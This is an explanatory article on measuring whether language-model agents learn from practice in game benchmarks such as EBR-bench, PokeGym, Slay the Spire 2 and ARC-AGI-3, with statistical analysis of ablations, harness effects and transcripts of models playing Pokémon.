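Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than any earlier model. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, Astra completed every objective in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let it bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel planning, so a perfect score was weak evidence that Astra had become better at either.

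Epoch AI announced on September 22, on its regularly updated benchmark page *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, that the card was no longer allowed. Earlier models had used it too, but none had worked out how to get the most from it. Removing the card didn't significantly change the scores of several other leading models, so the older results probably remain comparable.

One objection to the ban is that Astra broke no rules, and finding the strongest card in an unfamiliar game is a good example of the learning the benchmark is meant to detect. The best human participant had used the same card. Epoch AI accepts that the approach was legitimate but wants to measure a broader ability than finding one trick. The ban also avoids a ceiling effect.

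Both scores are informative, and the difference between them would be a useful diagnostic metric in its own right:

card dependence = score with the card allowed − score with the card banned

Epoch AI plans to run new models both with and without the card ban, but the leaderboard includes only results with the ban. The human results date from before the ban, so the top human score is a somewhat unfair standard for a model that can't use the card.

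### Separating practice from starting ability

A high final score doesn't show that an agent learned anything, because it might have played just as well the first time. To measure the effect of practice, Epoch AI compares runs in which the agent plays 10 or 18 times with runs in which it plays only twice and knows that both playthroughs count.

ablated learning score = best of the last two playthroughs after practice − best of two playthroughs without practice

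Taking the better of two playthroughs gives higher numbers than averaging them. A player who is equally likely to complete 4 or 10 objectives averages 7 per playthrough, but the better of two averages 8.5. Some of this effect cancels out because both halves of the formula use the better of two.

People can't forget a game and start again, so the formula for humans subtracts the best of a person's first two playthroughs from the best of their last two. This can exaggerate learning if the person spends the early games experimenting instead of trying to score well. Suppose a player completes 4 objectives while experimenting, would have completed 6 if the first games had counted, and completes 8 at the end. The formula for humans gives a gain of 4, while the formula for models gives 2. Epoch AI read the human games and found nobody who treated the early ones as throwaways, so this is less of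 a concern.

The human players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Fifteen people started between mid-July and mid-August 2026, and two dropped out early. Players received $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives and another 25% for at least 15. They used a text interface built on the same game engine as the models' version. They could stop early by announcing that their next two playthroughs would be the ones that counted.

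Thirteen people from such networks do not represent the general public. Leaving out the two who quit raises the human average if they quit because they were doing badly. Some participants already had experience with the game, which would raise their final scores but leave them less to learn. The baseline is therefore a better measure of what committed players can achieve than of how fast people typically learn. Epoch AI reports that, since the release of Astra, leading models have scored above the median participant on average and have occasionally matched the best.

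### Summaries can change a score as much as practice

An agent in EBR-bench can keep what it has learned in notes it writes or in the summaries produced by compaction. Compaction happens several times in a single playthrough, so a detail recorded in neither place is soon lost.

In August, Epoch AI published results for five models at two settings. One setting triggered compaction at 250,000 tokens and the other at around 90% of the model's context window.

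| Model | Change in score at the lower setting | In objectives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

(The last column converts percentages of 21 objectives.)

Four of the five models scored at least slightly better with a shorter history. For GPT-5.5, the effect is about as large as that of the first strategy guide. Moving GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 from the longer history to the shorter one changes the gap between them by more than five objectives, so neither setting is a neutral basis for comparing them.

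For a while, Epoch AI ran each model at both settings and published the better result. This avoided penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate a model's true average. Since September, all models have used 250,000 tokens except the Fable series, which uses the longer history.

Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, reviewed the benchmark in July. It praised the design of the game tasks but doubted that they gave models a fair chance to learn. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategies and left contradictions in them. The auditor suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction, and scheduling compaction between stages of the game. Epoch AI declined all three suggestions, arguing that a capable agent should manage its own notes and cope with interruptions.

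The disagreement is about whether to measure the most a model can learn or how much it learns with little support, which is closer to how people use these systems. Giving models more help would bring the benchmark closer to measuring the most they can learn. Without that help, a low learning score doesn't show that a model can't learn, and Epoch AI concedes that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit.

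The auditor also suggested that every model use the same compaction method. Epoch AI found this persuasive but kept each company's own service, because that is what customers would normally use. As a result, a difference between two companies' models may partly come from the summaries their compaction services produce.

The auditor also proposed runs without notes or compaction, to isolate what each contributes. Epoch AI considered that impractical and offered the ablated learning score as an approximation. The two-playthrough runs involve far fewer notes and summaries, but the agents also have less experience of the game, so the score measures the value of practice as a whole and doesn't isolate how much of it came from the notes.

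### Newer models learn from practice

At the time of the audit, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives after ten playthroughs than after two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI also observed that more capable models took better notes.

The smaller gains may be luck. Suppose an agent's score has a standard deviation of two objectives across runs. With five runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about 1.3 objectives. A gain of two could then easily occur by chance, but a gain of five almost certainly would not, unless it came from the best of many settings tried.

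In the newest results, reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. If Ou compares them with humans using the two formulas above, the comparison may understate how close the models are to human players, because the human formula tends to give higher gains.

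The claim that these models were the first conflicts slightly with the October result, in which Opus 5.5 gained five objectives. That result came from one particular setting, which may explain the difference. Either way, a finding that was correct in July no longer held for the best models by December.

Epoch AI tried giving earlier models 18 playthroughs instead of ten, saw little effect, and dropped the longer runs in September because of their cost. The models that learn well from ten playthroughs came later, so that result doesn't show whether they would keep improving with more. Epoch AI has also added a version in which a lead agent can direct up to four others playing at the same time. This is meant to make agents try more varied strategies, since the deck counts showed too little variety.

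### Learning that doesn't produce wins

EBR-bench gives credit for each objective, so its score can reflect partial improvement. In a game scored only as a win or a loss, a player can learn a good deal and still lose every time. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* examined this in three games, with 32 master's and doctoral students as the human players.

Four in a Row is another name for Connect Four. Othello6 is Othello on a 6 × 6 board, where a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. In CircleCat, the player places one wall per turn to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Beginners are tempted to extend or block the most obvious line in Four in a Row, capture as many discs as possible in Othello6, and put the wall next to the cat in CircleCat, while better players look further ahead.

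The study also tested four language-model agents that are designed to learn from their own games: CEL, EvoTest, EvolveR and ReasoningBank. They keep lessons such as rules, strategy advice or reflections, without training the model on the game. The published agent curves cover 75 games of each type. These are the shares of games won:

| Player | Four in a Row, first 10 → last 10 | Othello6, first 10 → last 10 | CircleCat, first 10 → last 10 |
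|---|---|---|---|
| Median human | 0% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 20% → 20% |
| EvolveR | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| CEL, EvoTest and ReasoningBank | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Judging by these figures, the human players hardly learned either. But the human comparison is less sensitive to learning than it looks. Participants had to play at least 11 games, and for someone who played exactly 11, the first ten and the last ten have nine games in common, so even a large improvement would barely change the win rate.

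### Comparing each move with a beginner's

The study therefore compares each move with the one that the beginner's strategy would choose. A program first gives every legal move a value. For Four in a Row it is a solver, for Othello6 it searches five moves ahead, and for CircleCat it uses a score for how well a wall contains the cat:

containment = 3 × extra steps to the nearest exit + 1.5 × exits closed + 0.05 × cells cut off

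with another 20 points for a wall that closes off every exit.

*Greedy trap avoidance* looks only at positions where the beginner's move is clearly worse than the best one:

greedy trap avoidance = traps in which the player's move beats the beginner's / all traps

*Greedy value difference* covers every position and also measures how much better the move was. It first converts the values *V* of the legal moves into shares *P* that add up to 1:

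*P*(move) = e^(*V*(move)/τ) / sum of e^(*V*/τ) over all legal moves

where τ sets how strongly the best moves stand out. Then

greedy value difference = average of [*P*(player's move) − *P*(beginner's move)]

In an invented CircleCat position, consider three possible walls and ignore the rest of the board.

| Wall | Extra steps | Exits closed | Cells cut off | Containment | Share, with τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
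| Next to the cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.12 |
| Across a side path | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 0.25 |
| Across the main gap | 1 | 2 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.64 |

The best wall is worth 3.4 points more than the beginner's. The study counts a CircleCat position as a trap when this margin is at least one point, so this position qualifies. A player who blocks the main gap avoids the trap and adds 0.64 − 0.12 = 0.52 to the value difference. A player who blocks the side path gets the same credit for avoiding the trap but adds only 0.13. Blocking the cell next to the cat adds nothing.

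### People improved, agents wavered

The median human improved on both measures within the first ten games, though the CircleCat results were noisy. The study also used measures specific to each game and compared each person's first three games with their last three. The final column below, calculated from the published counts, gives the chance of at least as many people improving as did if each had been equally likely to get better or worse.

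| Game | Measure | People who improved | Chance if nobody learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Share of moves that match the solver's choice | 12 of 12 | 0.02% |
| Four in a Row | Preference for central columns early on | 12 of 12 | 0.02% |
| Four in a Row | Accuracy when one move is much the best | 11 of 12 | 0.3% |
| Othello6 | Accuracy when one move is much the best | 10 of 11 | 0.6% |
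| Othello6 | Own legal moves minus the opponent's | 7 of 11 | 27% |
| CircleCat | Extra steps to the nearest exit | 9 of 9 | 0.2% |
| CircleCat | Exits closed | 9 of 9 | 0.2% |
| CircleCat | Cells cut off | 8 of 9 | 2% |

All but one of these results are good evidence of learning, which the win rates barely showed. The exception is the count of legal moves in Othello6, where seven of 11 could easily be chance.

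Some agents, by contrast, found better moves in one stretch of games but returned to weaker ones later. Their gains also varied from one method to another.

One weakness of these measures is that a player can avoid a trap by accident, since many other moves may be better when the beginner's move is bad. In the three-wall example, choosing at random avoids the trap two times in three and adds an average of 0.22 to the value difference. An agent that only became more erratic could therefore seem to have learned. Measuring a random player would show how large this effect is in real games.

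The measures also overlap. CircleCat's containment score is built from the same three quantities listed separately in the table, so a rise in its value difference doesn't independently confirm the others. The program that values Othello6 moves likewise gives points for having more legal moves than the opponent. The Four in a Row results are the most convincing, because a solver rates the moves by the outcome they lead to, regardless of playing style.

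### Notes that contain the answer

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* sorts the agents' failures into four levels. An agent may miscalculate the position after a move, misjudge which position is better, fail to turn a written principle into moves, or fail to change its play after repeated experience. A failure at an early level can cause failures at later levels.

CEL's 50th game of Four in a Row is an example of the first level. The agent had accumulated a very long strategy text and was checking for immediate wins. It announced that its next piece would complete a vertical line of four, but the game continued and the agent lost. Although it had the right routine, it had miscalculated where the pieces were, and longer strategy notes would not correct that.

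Before game 50 of CircleCat, CEL's notes included advice to close gaps shared by several escape routes rather than merely fill cells near the cat. The agent still waited until the cat was one step from the top edge before blocking an exit there, and the cat escaped. CEL then lengthened its notes by about 11%. In game 51, the cat approached the same edge, the agent blocked one of two open exits, and the cat escaped through the other, the same cell it had used in game 50.

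How much an agent writes after a loss is therefore a poor measure of learning. CEL had saved the relevant advice, so it failed at a later step. It may not have found the advice among thousands of words of other notes, or it may have found it but not known which wall the advice called for. Replacing the notes with one short rule about closing the top exits early would help distinguish these two explanations. If the agent then acted in time, the length of the notes was probably the problem.

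## Experiments that change one component of the agent

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or changes one component of an agent and keeps the rest fixed. Replacing CEL's long notes with one short rule would be an example. Logs alone rarely identify the cause of a failure, because forgetting, misreading the map and poor planning can all produce the same moves. But if an agent keeps returning to an empty room and stops once a tester gives it a list of the rooms it has visited, forgetting becomes the most likely explanation.

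The calculation is a subtraction:

effect of a component = metric with the component − metric without it

Both versions of the agent should use the same model and play the same game with the same random seeds and move limit. But changing one component often affects another. For example, adding a record of past events also makes the prompt longer, which alone may change how the model plays. A tester can check for this by substituting a dummy record of the same length from another game. If the dummy helps as much as the real record, the improvement didn't come from the information in the real record.

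### What each change should do

The expected change in the diagnostic metrics differs for each suspected fault. In the table below, "outcome only" means testers changed the component but reported wins, scores or success rates instead of the metric in the middle column.

| Change to the agent | Expected result if that component was at fault | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Add a record of places visited | Revisits and exploration errors fall | Yes |
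| Replace one reasoned answer with a vote among several | Consecutive switches fall | Yes |
| Supply a list of legal moves | Illegal moves fall, but legal moves get no better | Illegal moves only |
| Supply the game state as text instead of images | Moves into obstacles fall | Outcome only |
| Tell the agent when it is stuck | Streaks of blocked moves get shorter | Outcome only |
| Add strategic advice | Late losses and unused potions fall | Outcome only |
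| Improve the agent's model of the game's rules | Predictions improve and the agent needs fewer actions | Yes, with mixed results |

The evidence for the record of visited places and for voting comes from the earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 in a grid world and with PokéLLMon. The outcome-only entries are weaker evidence about causes, because a change can raise the success rate for a reason the tester did not expect.

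### Five layers of memory in Slay the Spire 2

Many agents add every observation and answer to one growing history, which makes it hard to take out one kind of information and leave the rest. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, gave their agent a fresh message for every decision instead. The harness assembles the message from five layers:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed instructions |
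| 2 | A description of the type of decision and the legal answers |
| 3 | Rules for the cards, relics and enemies involved |
| 4 | Summaries of earlier runs |
| 5 | Strategic advice that appears when the situation matches its trigger |

The agent played the Silent character at Ascension 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the strategic decisions, a median of 67 per run, and simple rules or a faster model made about 500 others. The researchers froze the stored memory and compared five versions of the agent over ten games each. A win scored 100 points, and any other run scored the number of the floor reached plus about 17 points for each boss defeated.

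| Version | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Stripped-down prompt, no advice or summaries | 3 of 10 | 70.4 |
| Full prompt, no advice or summaries | 4 of 10 | 69.6 |
| Full prompt and hand-written advice | 6 of 10 | 85.5 |
| Full prompt and advice filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 |
| Full prompt, hand-written advice and summaries | 6 of 10 | 82.1 |

The largest difference is between three wins and six. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the version made no difference. In that case, the nine wins would be scattered at random over the 20 games. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine games are wins. The number that give the stripped-down version exactly *k* of them is

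(ways to choose *k* of its 10 games) × (ways to choose 9 − *k* of the other 10)

For *k* = 3 this is 120 × 210 = 25,200. For two, one and no wins, the counts are 5,400, 450 and 10. The total is 31,060, or 18.5% of all arrangements. Another 18.5% have a gap at least as large in the other direction, so the *p*-value is 0.37. Luck alone would produce a gap of three or more wins more than a third of the time.

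The comparison changes the prompt as well as the advice. When both versions use the full prompt, advice raises the number of wins from four to six (*p* = 0.66 on the same test). When all versions are pooled, those with advice won 18 of 30 games and those without it won seven of 20 (*p* = 0.15). Cheng and colleagues therefore describe the result as directional. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in win rate from 30% to 60%, a tester would need 40 to 50 games per version, and for a rise from 40% to 60%, about 100.

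In a separate test, the agent moved up one Ascension level after each win and retried after each loss. Versions that updated their memory between runs got as far as attempting levels 6 to 8, while versions without these updates stopped at levels 2 to 4. This suggests the updates help, but an agent that can retry will also climb higher if it gets more runs.

The researchers also ran two public agents that keep a growing history and use the same Gemini model for decisions. Both lost all five of their games, and in one run the prompt grew to about 500,000 tokens. But these agents also differed in how many actions they took per model call, how much the model reasoned, and which patch of the game they played, and one often submitted invalid actions. Comparing complete agents therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from memory.

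Cheng and colleagues released 298 completed trajectories, each labelled with the agent version that produced it. If the records are detailed enough, other researchers could use them to check the prediction about unused potions without running any new games.

### Modules for seeing and remembering

Two studies tested perception and memory modules across several games. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the perception module of *lmgame-Bench* (2025) reads the board from the game's software and gives it to the model as symbols. This improved play, so trouble reading the image must have caused some of the failures. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found the same in Sokoban and in Tetris, where o4-mini gained the most.

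Memory helped most in 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together on a 4 × 4 board. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did poorly without help but improved substantially with memory, and results varied less from game to game. Both studies present this as evidence that memory matters for long-term planning.

That reading is open to doubt, because the whole 2048 board is always visible and an ideal player wouldn't need to remember anything. In *lmgame-Bench*, the memory module also includes reflections on past play written by a separate model, o3, so some of the gain may come from o3's reasoning. Giving the agent the history without the reflections would separate the effect of the history from that of o3's reasoning.

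*lmgame-Bench* also used a paired *t*-test to compare results with and without the harness, and found a statistically significant gain with it. Pairing the results keeps differences in strength between models from obscuring the harness's effect. Because the test covered the whole harness, it doesn't show which module produced the gain.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 models on 12 commercial and puzzle games, from Street Fighter III to Stardew Valley. Modules such as reflection and planning are separate parts of the harness, so a tester can swap one without rewriting the rest. Proprietary models improved with longer sequences of modules, while open models gained little. The models also benefited too little from images.

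The interface limits what such a test can find. In Orak's version of Super Mario, Mario always runs to the right, and the model only chooses how high he jumps, using the coordinates of nearby objects. The agent can't get lost or turn the wrong way, so adding a map would probably do little, even for a model with poor spatial memory. Eight people rated how much each Orak game demands of a player in seven areas, including spatial reasoning, long-term planning and error handling. A tester could use these ratings to predict which module should help in which game.

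Reasoning is harder to isolate because a tester can't remove it from a language model. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* uses small games with exact solutions to test whether errors come from recalled strategies or from flawed reasoning about the current position. Its software separates the rules of the game from the text the model reads, so a tester can reword a familiar game without changing the best moves. Rewording should hurt an agent that relies on recall more than one that works out each move.

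### Three levels of instruction in PokeGym

A tester can also vary the information in the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *PokeGym* (April 2026), did this in the three-dimensional game Pokémon Legends: Z-A. The agent sees only images, while a separate program reads the game's memory to check whether it has succeeded. Each of ten quests comes with three levels of instruction. For one quest they are, in paraphrase:

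- *Visual-Guided*: enter the house, then find and talk to the hotel owner behind the reception desk.
- *Step-Guided*: enter the house, then find and talk to the hotel owner.
- *Goal-Only*: find and talk to the hotel owner.

The Visual-Guided level is meant to test visual grounding, the ability to match a description to something on the screen. Without the visual cues, the agent must infer what a hotel owner looks like and where one would stand. Without the steps, it must also plan and explore. The change in success rate from one level to the next is more informative than the rate at any one level, because every level requires the agent to see and move.

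These are the success rates of four of the eight models, averaged over navigation, interaction and mixed tasks:

| Model | Visual-Guided | Step-Guided | Goal-Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.5% | 74.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.4% | 56.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 60.0% | 37.2% | 46.1% |

Removing the steps made no difference in Claude's navigation and interaction tasks, but its successes in mixed tasks, which combine several kinds of play, fell from nine of 15 to one of 15, so it probably had trouble planning long tasks. Qwen did worse without the visual cues, which suggests that it depended on them to recognise its targets.

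Gemini succeeded in 37 of 50 runs without the visual cues and 21 of 50 with them, the opposite of what the design predicts. The difference is unlikely to be luck. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detailed cues distracted it. If so, its low Visual-Guided score doesn't show that it had trouble matching words to images.

### Getting stuck, with and without noticing

Many PokeGym failures involved agents walking into obstacles. The *ineffective move rate* is the share of steps with a movement command on which the character didn't move. Across models and tasks, its correlation with success was between −0.52 and −0.65, depending on the level of instruction. Zhang and colleagues sorted the failed runs of five models into four types:

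| Model | Stuck without noticing | Stuck and aware of it | Never found the target | Saw the target but failed to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.7% | 45.5% | 14.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | 26.4% | 11.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2% | 17.3% | 11.5% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 32.9% | 12.4% | 15.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 44.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

GPT-5.2 assigned the labels by comparing each agent's written reasoning with its actual position. Its labels agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 100 runs (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the large differences between models are probably real.

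The types imply that telling an agent it is stuck should help if it hasn't noticed, but not if it already knows. The researchers tested this with an ablation on GPT-5.2, which usually knew when it was stuck. Whenever it made three ineffective moves in a row, they either told it that it was stuck or made it take some steps automatically.

| Response to three ineffective moves | Average success |
|---|---|
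| None | 58.7% |
| A message that the agent is stuck | 43.3% |
| Three forced steps back | 62.2% |
| Two forced steps back and a turn of the camera | 50.0% |

The message didn't help GPT-5.2, as expected from the failure types. The evidence that forced steps back help is weaker. The published percentages suggest that each variant had 50 runs and the unchanged agent had 150. With that few runs, the gain from stepping back could easily be due to chance, and a drop as large as the one after the message would occur by chance about one time in 12. The most useful follow-up would be to give the message to Qwen3-VL-30B, which was often stuck without detecting it. If the failure types are right, it should benefit much more than GPT-5.2.

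The ineffective move rate can also be misleading when the action part of the interface changes. With ready-made commands, three at a time, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 31.7% of navigation runs and had an ineffective move rate of 7.7%. With direct joystick control, one action at a time, it succeeded in 50% of runs, but its ineffective move rate was 45.5%. The metric seems to count model calls, so a call that produces three actions would count as ineffective only if none of them moved the character, which lowers the rate by definition. Ineffective move rates are therefore comparable only between agents that take the same number of actions per call.

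### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. It receives no rules, no goal and no explanation of the controls. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, set out the scoring formula. For each completed level,

level score = 100 × (human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115

The human figure is roughly the median for people playing the game for the first time. An uncompleted level scores 0. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

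In this invented game, the agent completes two of three levels:

| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 115 (400 before the limit) | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | not completed | 0 | 3 |

The game score is (1 × 115 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0)/6, or 27.5. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human earns a quarter of the points for a level. Thinking does not lower the score, so a harness that lets the agent test plans in a simulation before acting can raise the score considerably.

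Suppose a model scores 70% with one harness and 100% with another. Most of the gap presumably comes from the harness, but the scores don't show what the second harness fixed. An agent that completed every level with 19% more actions than the human baseline would score about 70%, and so could one that played efficiently but failed to finish some later levels. The number of levels completed and the actions spent on each would distinguish the two.

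Real gaps between harnesses can be much larger. Claude Opus 4.8 has an official score of 1.5, but it scored 88.49 on the 25 public games with the Tycho harness, which stores every frame and lets the agent write notes and run Python code. Lehmann and colleagues point out that this isn't a controlled comparison, but their experiments with different versions of the harness allow a closer look at one component.

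### Better predictions, no clear gain in play

Tycho lets the agent build a *world model*, here a program that predicts the grid after each action and whether the level will end. The researchers compared four arrangements, each with Opus 4.8 and one run per game. The program may leave uncertain cells blank, and a prediction counts as correct only if every cell it fills in is right.

| Who maintains the world model | Score | Levels completed, of 183 | Program usable before an action | Correct predictions | Level endings predicted |
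|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.07 | 157 | | | |
| The player | 85.36 | 162 | 89.3% | 13.9% | 21.1% |
| A helper, when the player asks | 88.49 | 166 | 83.5% | 16.2% | 20.0% |
| A helper, mainly after wrong predictions | 83.07 | 162 | 52.0% | 88.1% | 77.7% |

The agent scored 79.07 even without a world model, so most of the gap between 1.5 and 88.49 must come from the rest of the harness or from other differences between the tests, such as the amount of reasoning allowed.

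Automatic repair made the predictions far more accurate, but the agent scored lower than when it asked for help itself. When the researchers resampled the 25 games, the difference ranged from 6.7 points in favour of automatic repair to 16.4 points against it. The much more accurate predictions therefore didn't clearly improve play, but the result doesn't prove that they harmed it either.

One possible reason is that the automatically repaired program was usable before only about half of the agent's actions, and the percentage of correct predictions excludes the rest. Another is that repairs used up resources. The helper ran 1,192 times, compared with 147 when the player decided, and five games ended because the agent reached its limit on model calls.

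The accuracy measure can also penalise errors in details that don't matter. In one maze game, the program left out the display of remaining moves but modelled the rooms and hazards correctly, and the agent used the program to find a 13-action route to the goal. If the program had predicted the display wrongly, its predictions would have counted as incorrect, even though the route would have been just as good.

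A program can also predict every movement correctly and still have the wrong goal. In the game sk48, the helper repeatedly reported that its program reproduced everything the agent had seen. But the agent had never completed a level, so nothing it had seen showed what completing one required. The agent and the helper guessed several goals from the pictures on the screen and carried out long plans to reach them. After 13 calls to the helper and 314 actions, the agent still had not completed a level. A tester should therefore report how accurately the program predicts level endings separately from how accurately it predicts movements.

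The score also has a ceiling effect. With a helper available on request, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100 on the public games, but GPT-5.6 Sol needed 7,766 actions and Opus 5 needed 6,641.

### When components compensate for each other

Removing one component shows what it contributes in the presence of all the others, and adding it to a bare agent shows what it contributes alone. The two answers can be very different. With two components, the difference is

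interaction = result with both − result with A only − result with B only + result with neither

The interaction is zero if the components work independently, negative if they interfere with each other or do the same job, and positive if each works better with the other.

In PokeGym, GPT-5.2 could receive the previous frame, views to the left and right, or both, in addition to the current view. These are its success rates on mixed tasks:

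| | Without side views | With side views |
|---|---|---|
| Without the previous frame | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| With the previous frame | 73.3% | 51.1% |

Adding the previous frame to the agent with only the current view raises its result by 40 points, but removing it from the full agent lowers the result by only 4, so a tester who ran only the second experiment might conclude that the frame hardly matters. The interaction is 51.1 − 73.3 − 46.7 + 33.3, or −35.6 points. Most of these cells appear to have only 15 runs, so even an interaction this large could be due to chance. Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects because they combine the errors in four results instead of two.

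Components that depend on each other create the opposite problem. *Mastering PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the same paper, expands the benchmark to 114 tasks and introduces an agent that adjusts three components between attempts at a task: its image processing (for example, cropping or sharpening), a written strategy, and a set of *macros*, or ready-made sequences of actions.

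| Version, all using GPT-5.4 | Success | Ineffective moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the three components | 37.2% | 13.5% |
| All three components | 60.2% | 5.6% |
| Without image processing | 39.8% | 6.5% |
| Without the strategy | 47.0% | 8.8% |
| Without macros | 50.4% | 7.8% |

Together, the three components add 23 points to the success rate. Removing them one at a time lowers it by 20.4, 13.2 and 9.8 points. These losses total 43.4 points, so they can't all be separate contributions to the 23-point gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck because removing image processing causes the largest drop. But without image processing, the strategy and macros add only 2.6 points, so image processing may be valuable mainly because the other two components need it. Measuring the success rate with image processing alone would help to settle this.

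Removing image processing reduced success the most but raised the ineffective move rate the least. It also hurt performance more on tasks that involve finding a target or interacting with something than on navigation tasks. Image processing therefore probably helped the agent more with recognising its targets than with avoiding walls.

In the Slay the Spire experiment, the summaries of earlier runs added no wins, but the researchers tested them only together with strategic advice, which may have contained the same lessons. Testing the agent with summaries but no advice would show whether the summaries are useless or only repeat what the advice already covers.

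The value of a component can also depend on the model. Cheng and colleagues gave two other models the advice and summaries derived from Gemini's games. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Each average comes from only five games, and neither model won any of them. In PokeGym, regular self-reflection raised Gemini 3 Pro's average success from 58.7% to 65.9%, though this gain could also be luck, and changed three other models' averages by about a point or less. Compaction settings in EBR-bench helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Claude Fable 5.

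Testing every combination of five components would require 2⁵ = 32 versions of the agent. At 100 games per version and 80 minutes per game, the median run time that Cheng and colleagues report, the games would take almost six months if played one after another. A smaller design tests the full agent, the bare agent, five versions that each lack one component and five that each have only one. Those 12 versions would take a little over two months and would reveal many of the cases in which components replace or depend on each other.

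## Reading transcripts of play, by people and by language models

Testing a dozen versions of an agent is impractical when one game lasts weeks, as it did when language models played Pokémon role-playing games on public streams in 2025 and 2026. People learned about the models' failures mostly by watching the streams and reading the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did at each step.

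### Weeks of Pokémon

The totals for three of these runs are:

| Model | Game | Steps | Hours | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Pokémon Blue | 106,505 | 813 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Pokémon Crystal | 9,454 | 108 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as of late 2025 | Pokémon Red | 48,854 | over 300 | No |

The 406 hours mentioned at the start are from a later run by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Karten and colleagues also list a 173-hour completion by Gemini 3 Pro and a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 got as far as Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. These totals can't be used to rank the models, because the games and harnesses differ and a step in one harness may cover more button presses than a step in another.

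Claude's run has an unusually detailed record of failures, because its harness stayed simple and some viewers followed it for most of a year. Earlier Claude models had been stuck for months at a gym and an enemy hideout. Opus 4.5 got through both, but slowly. To reach the gym, the player has to cut down a tree. Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling the building looking for an open path, and sometimes tried to cut through the roof.

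Claude then left for the hideout, a maze with arrow tiles that push the player along. At one spot the only way forward was over two arrow tiles on the left, but Claude's goal lay to the right. It came to this spot dozens of times, seemed to notice the arrows on fewer than five of them, and lost about 9,000 steps there. While looking for a lift, it once mistook a stretch of grey wall for one. In a later building, it had been searching for more than a week because it was wrongly convinced that what it needed was not an item on the floor. It was walking right next to such items without picking them up.

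Notes made some of these errors last longer, and a single false note could delay Claude for days. An agent that is stuck writes many notes, and most of them are wrong. When it gets through, the solution seems easy, so it may write one line about it or nothing. It also has little sense of how long the problem took, so it can't tell which solutions are worth recording. One hobbyist added a second model that gave hints when the player seemed stuck. This helped on balance, but the second model sometimes repeated a false belief from the transcript as advice.

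A record of milestones would show only that Claude passed the gym and the hideout. The circling and the arrow tiles took about 17,000 of its 48,854 steps, more than a third, but in a completed game they would appear only as a higher step count. Finishing is also weak evidence of good planning when the player can keep trying indefinitely. In 2014, thousands of people typed competing commands into a single game of Pokémon Red, with nobody in charge, and finished it in 392 hours (just over 16 days), less than half the time Gemini 2.5 Pro needed for its first run.

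The viewers' reports describe failures better than they explain them. Claude walked past a tree, then noticed it minutes later on its way back, after it had given up on finding an open path. It could evidently recognise the tree, so what looks like a failure of vision must have depended on what Claude was looking for. The harness may be partly to blame for the failure with the arrow tiles. It marked such tiles as obstacles, which made the maze easier overall but may have led Claude to dismiss the two it needed.

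### How much the harness did

Gemini's harness read the positions of cuttable trees from the game's memory and labelled them in the text the model received, so Gemini never had to find them in a picture. Its developer was also quicker to change the harness when the model struggled. Gemini, which completed the game, and Claude, which was delayed for months, were therefore doing different tasks, although both were called playing Pokémon.

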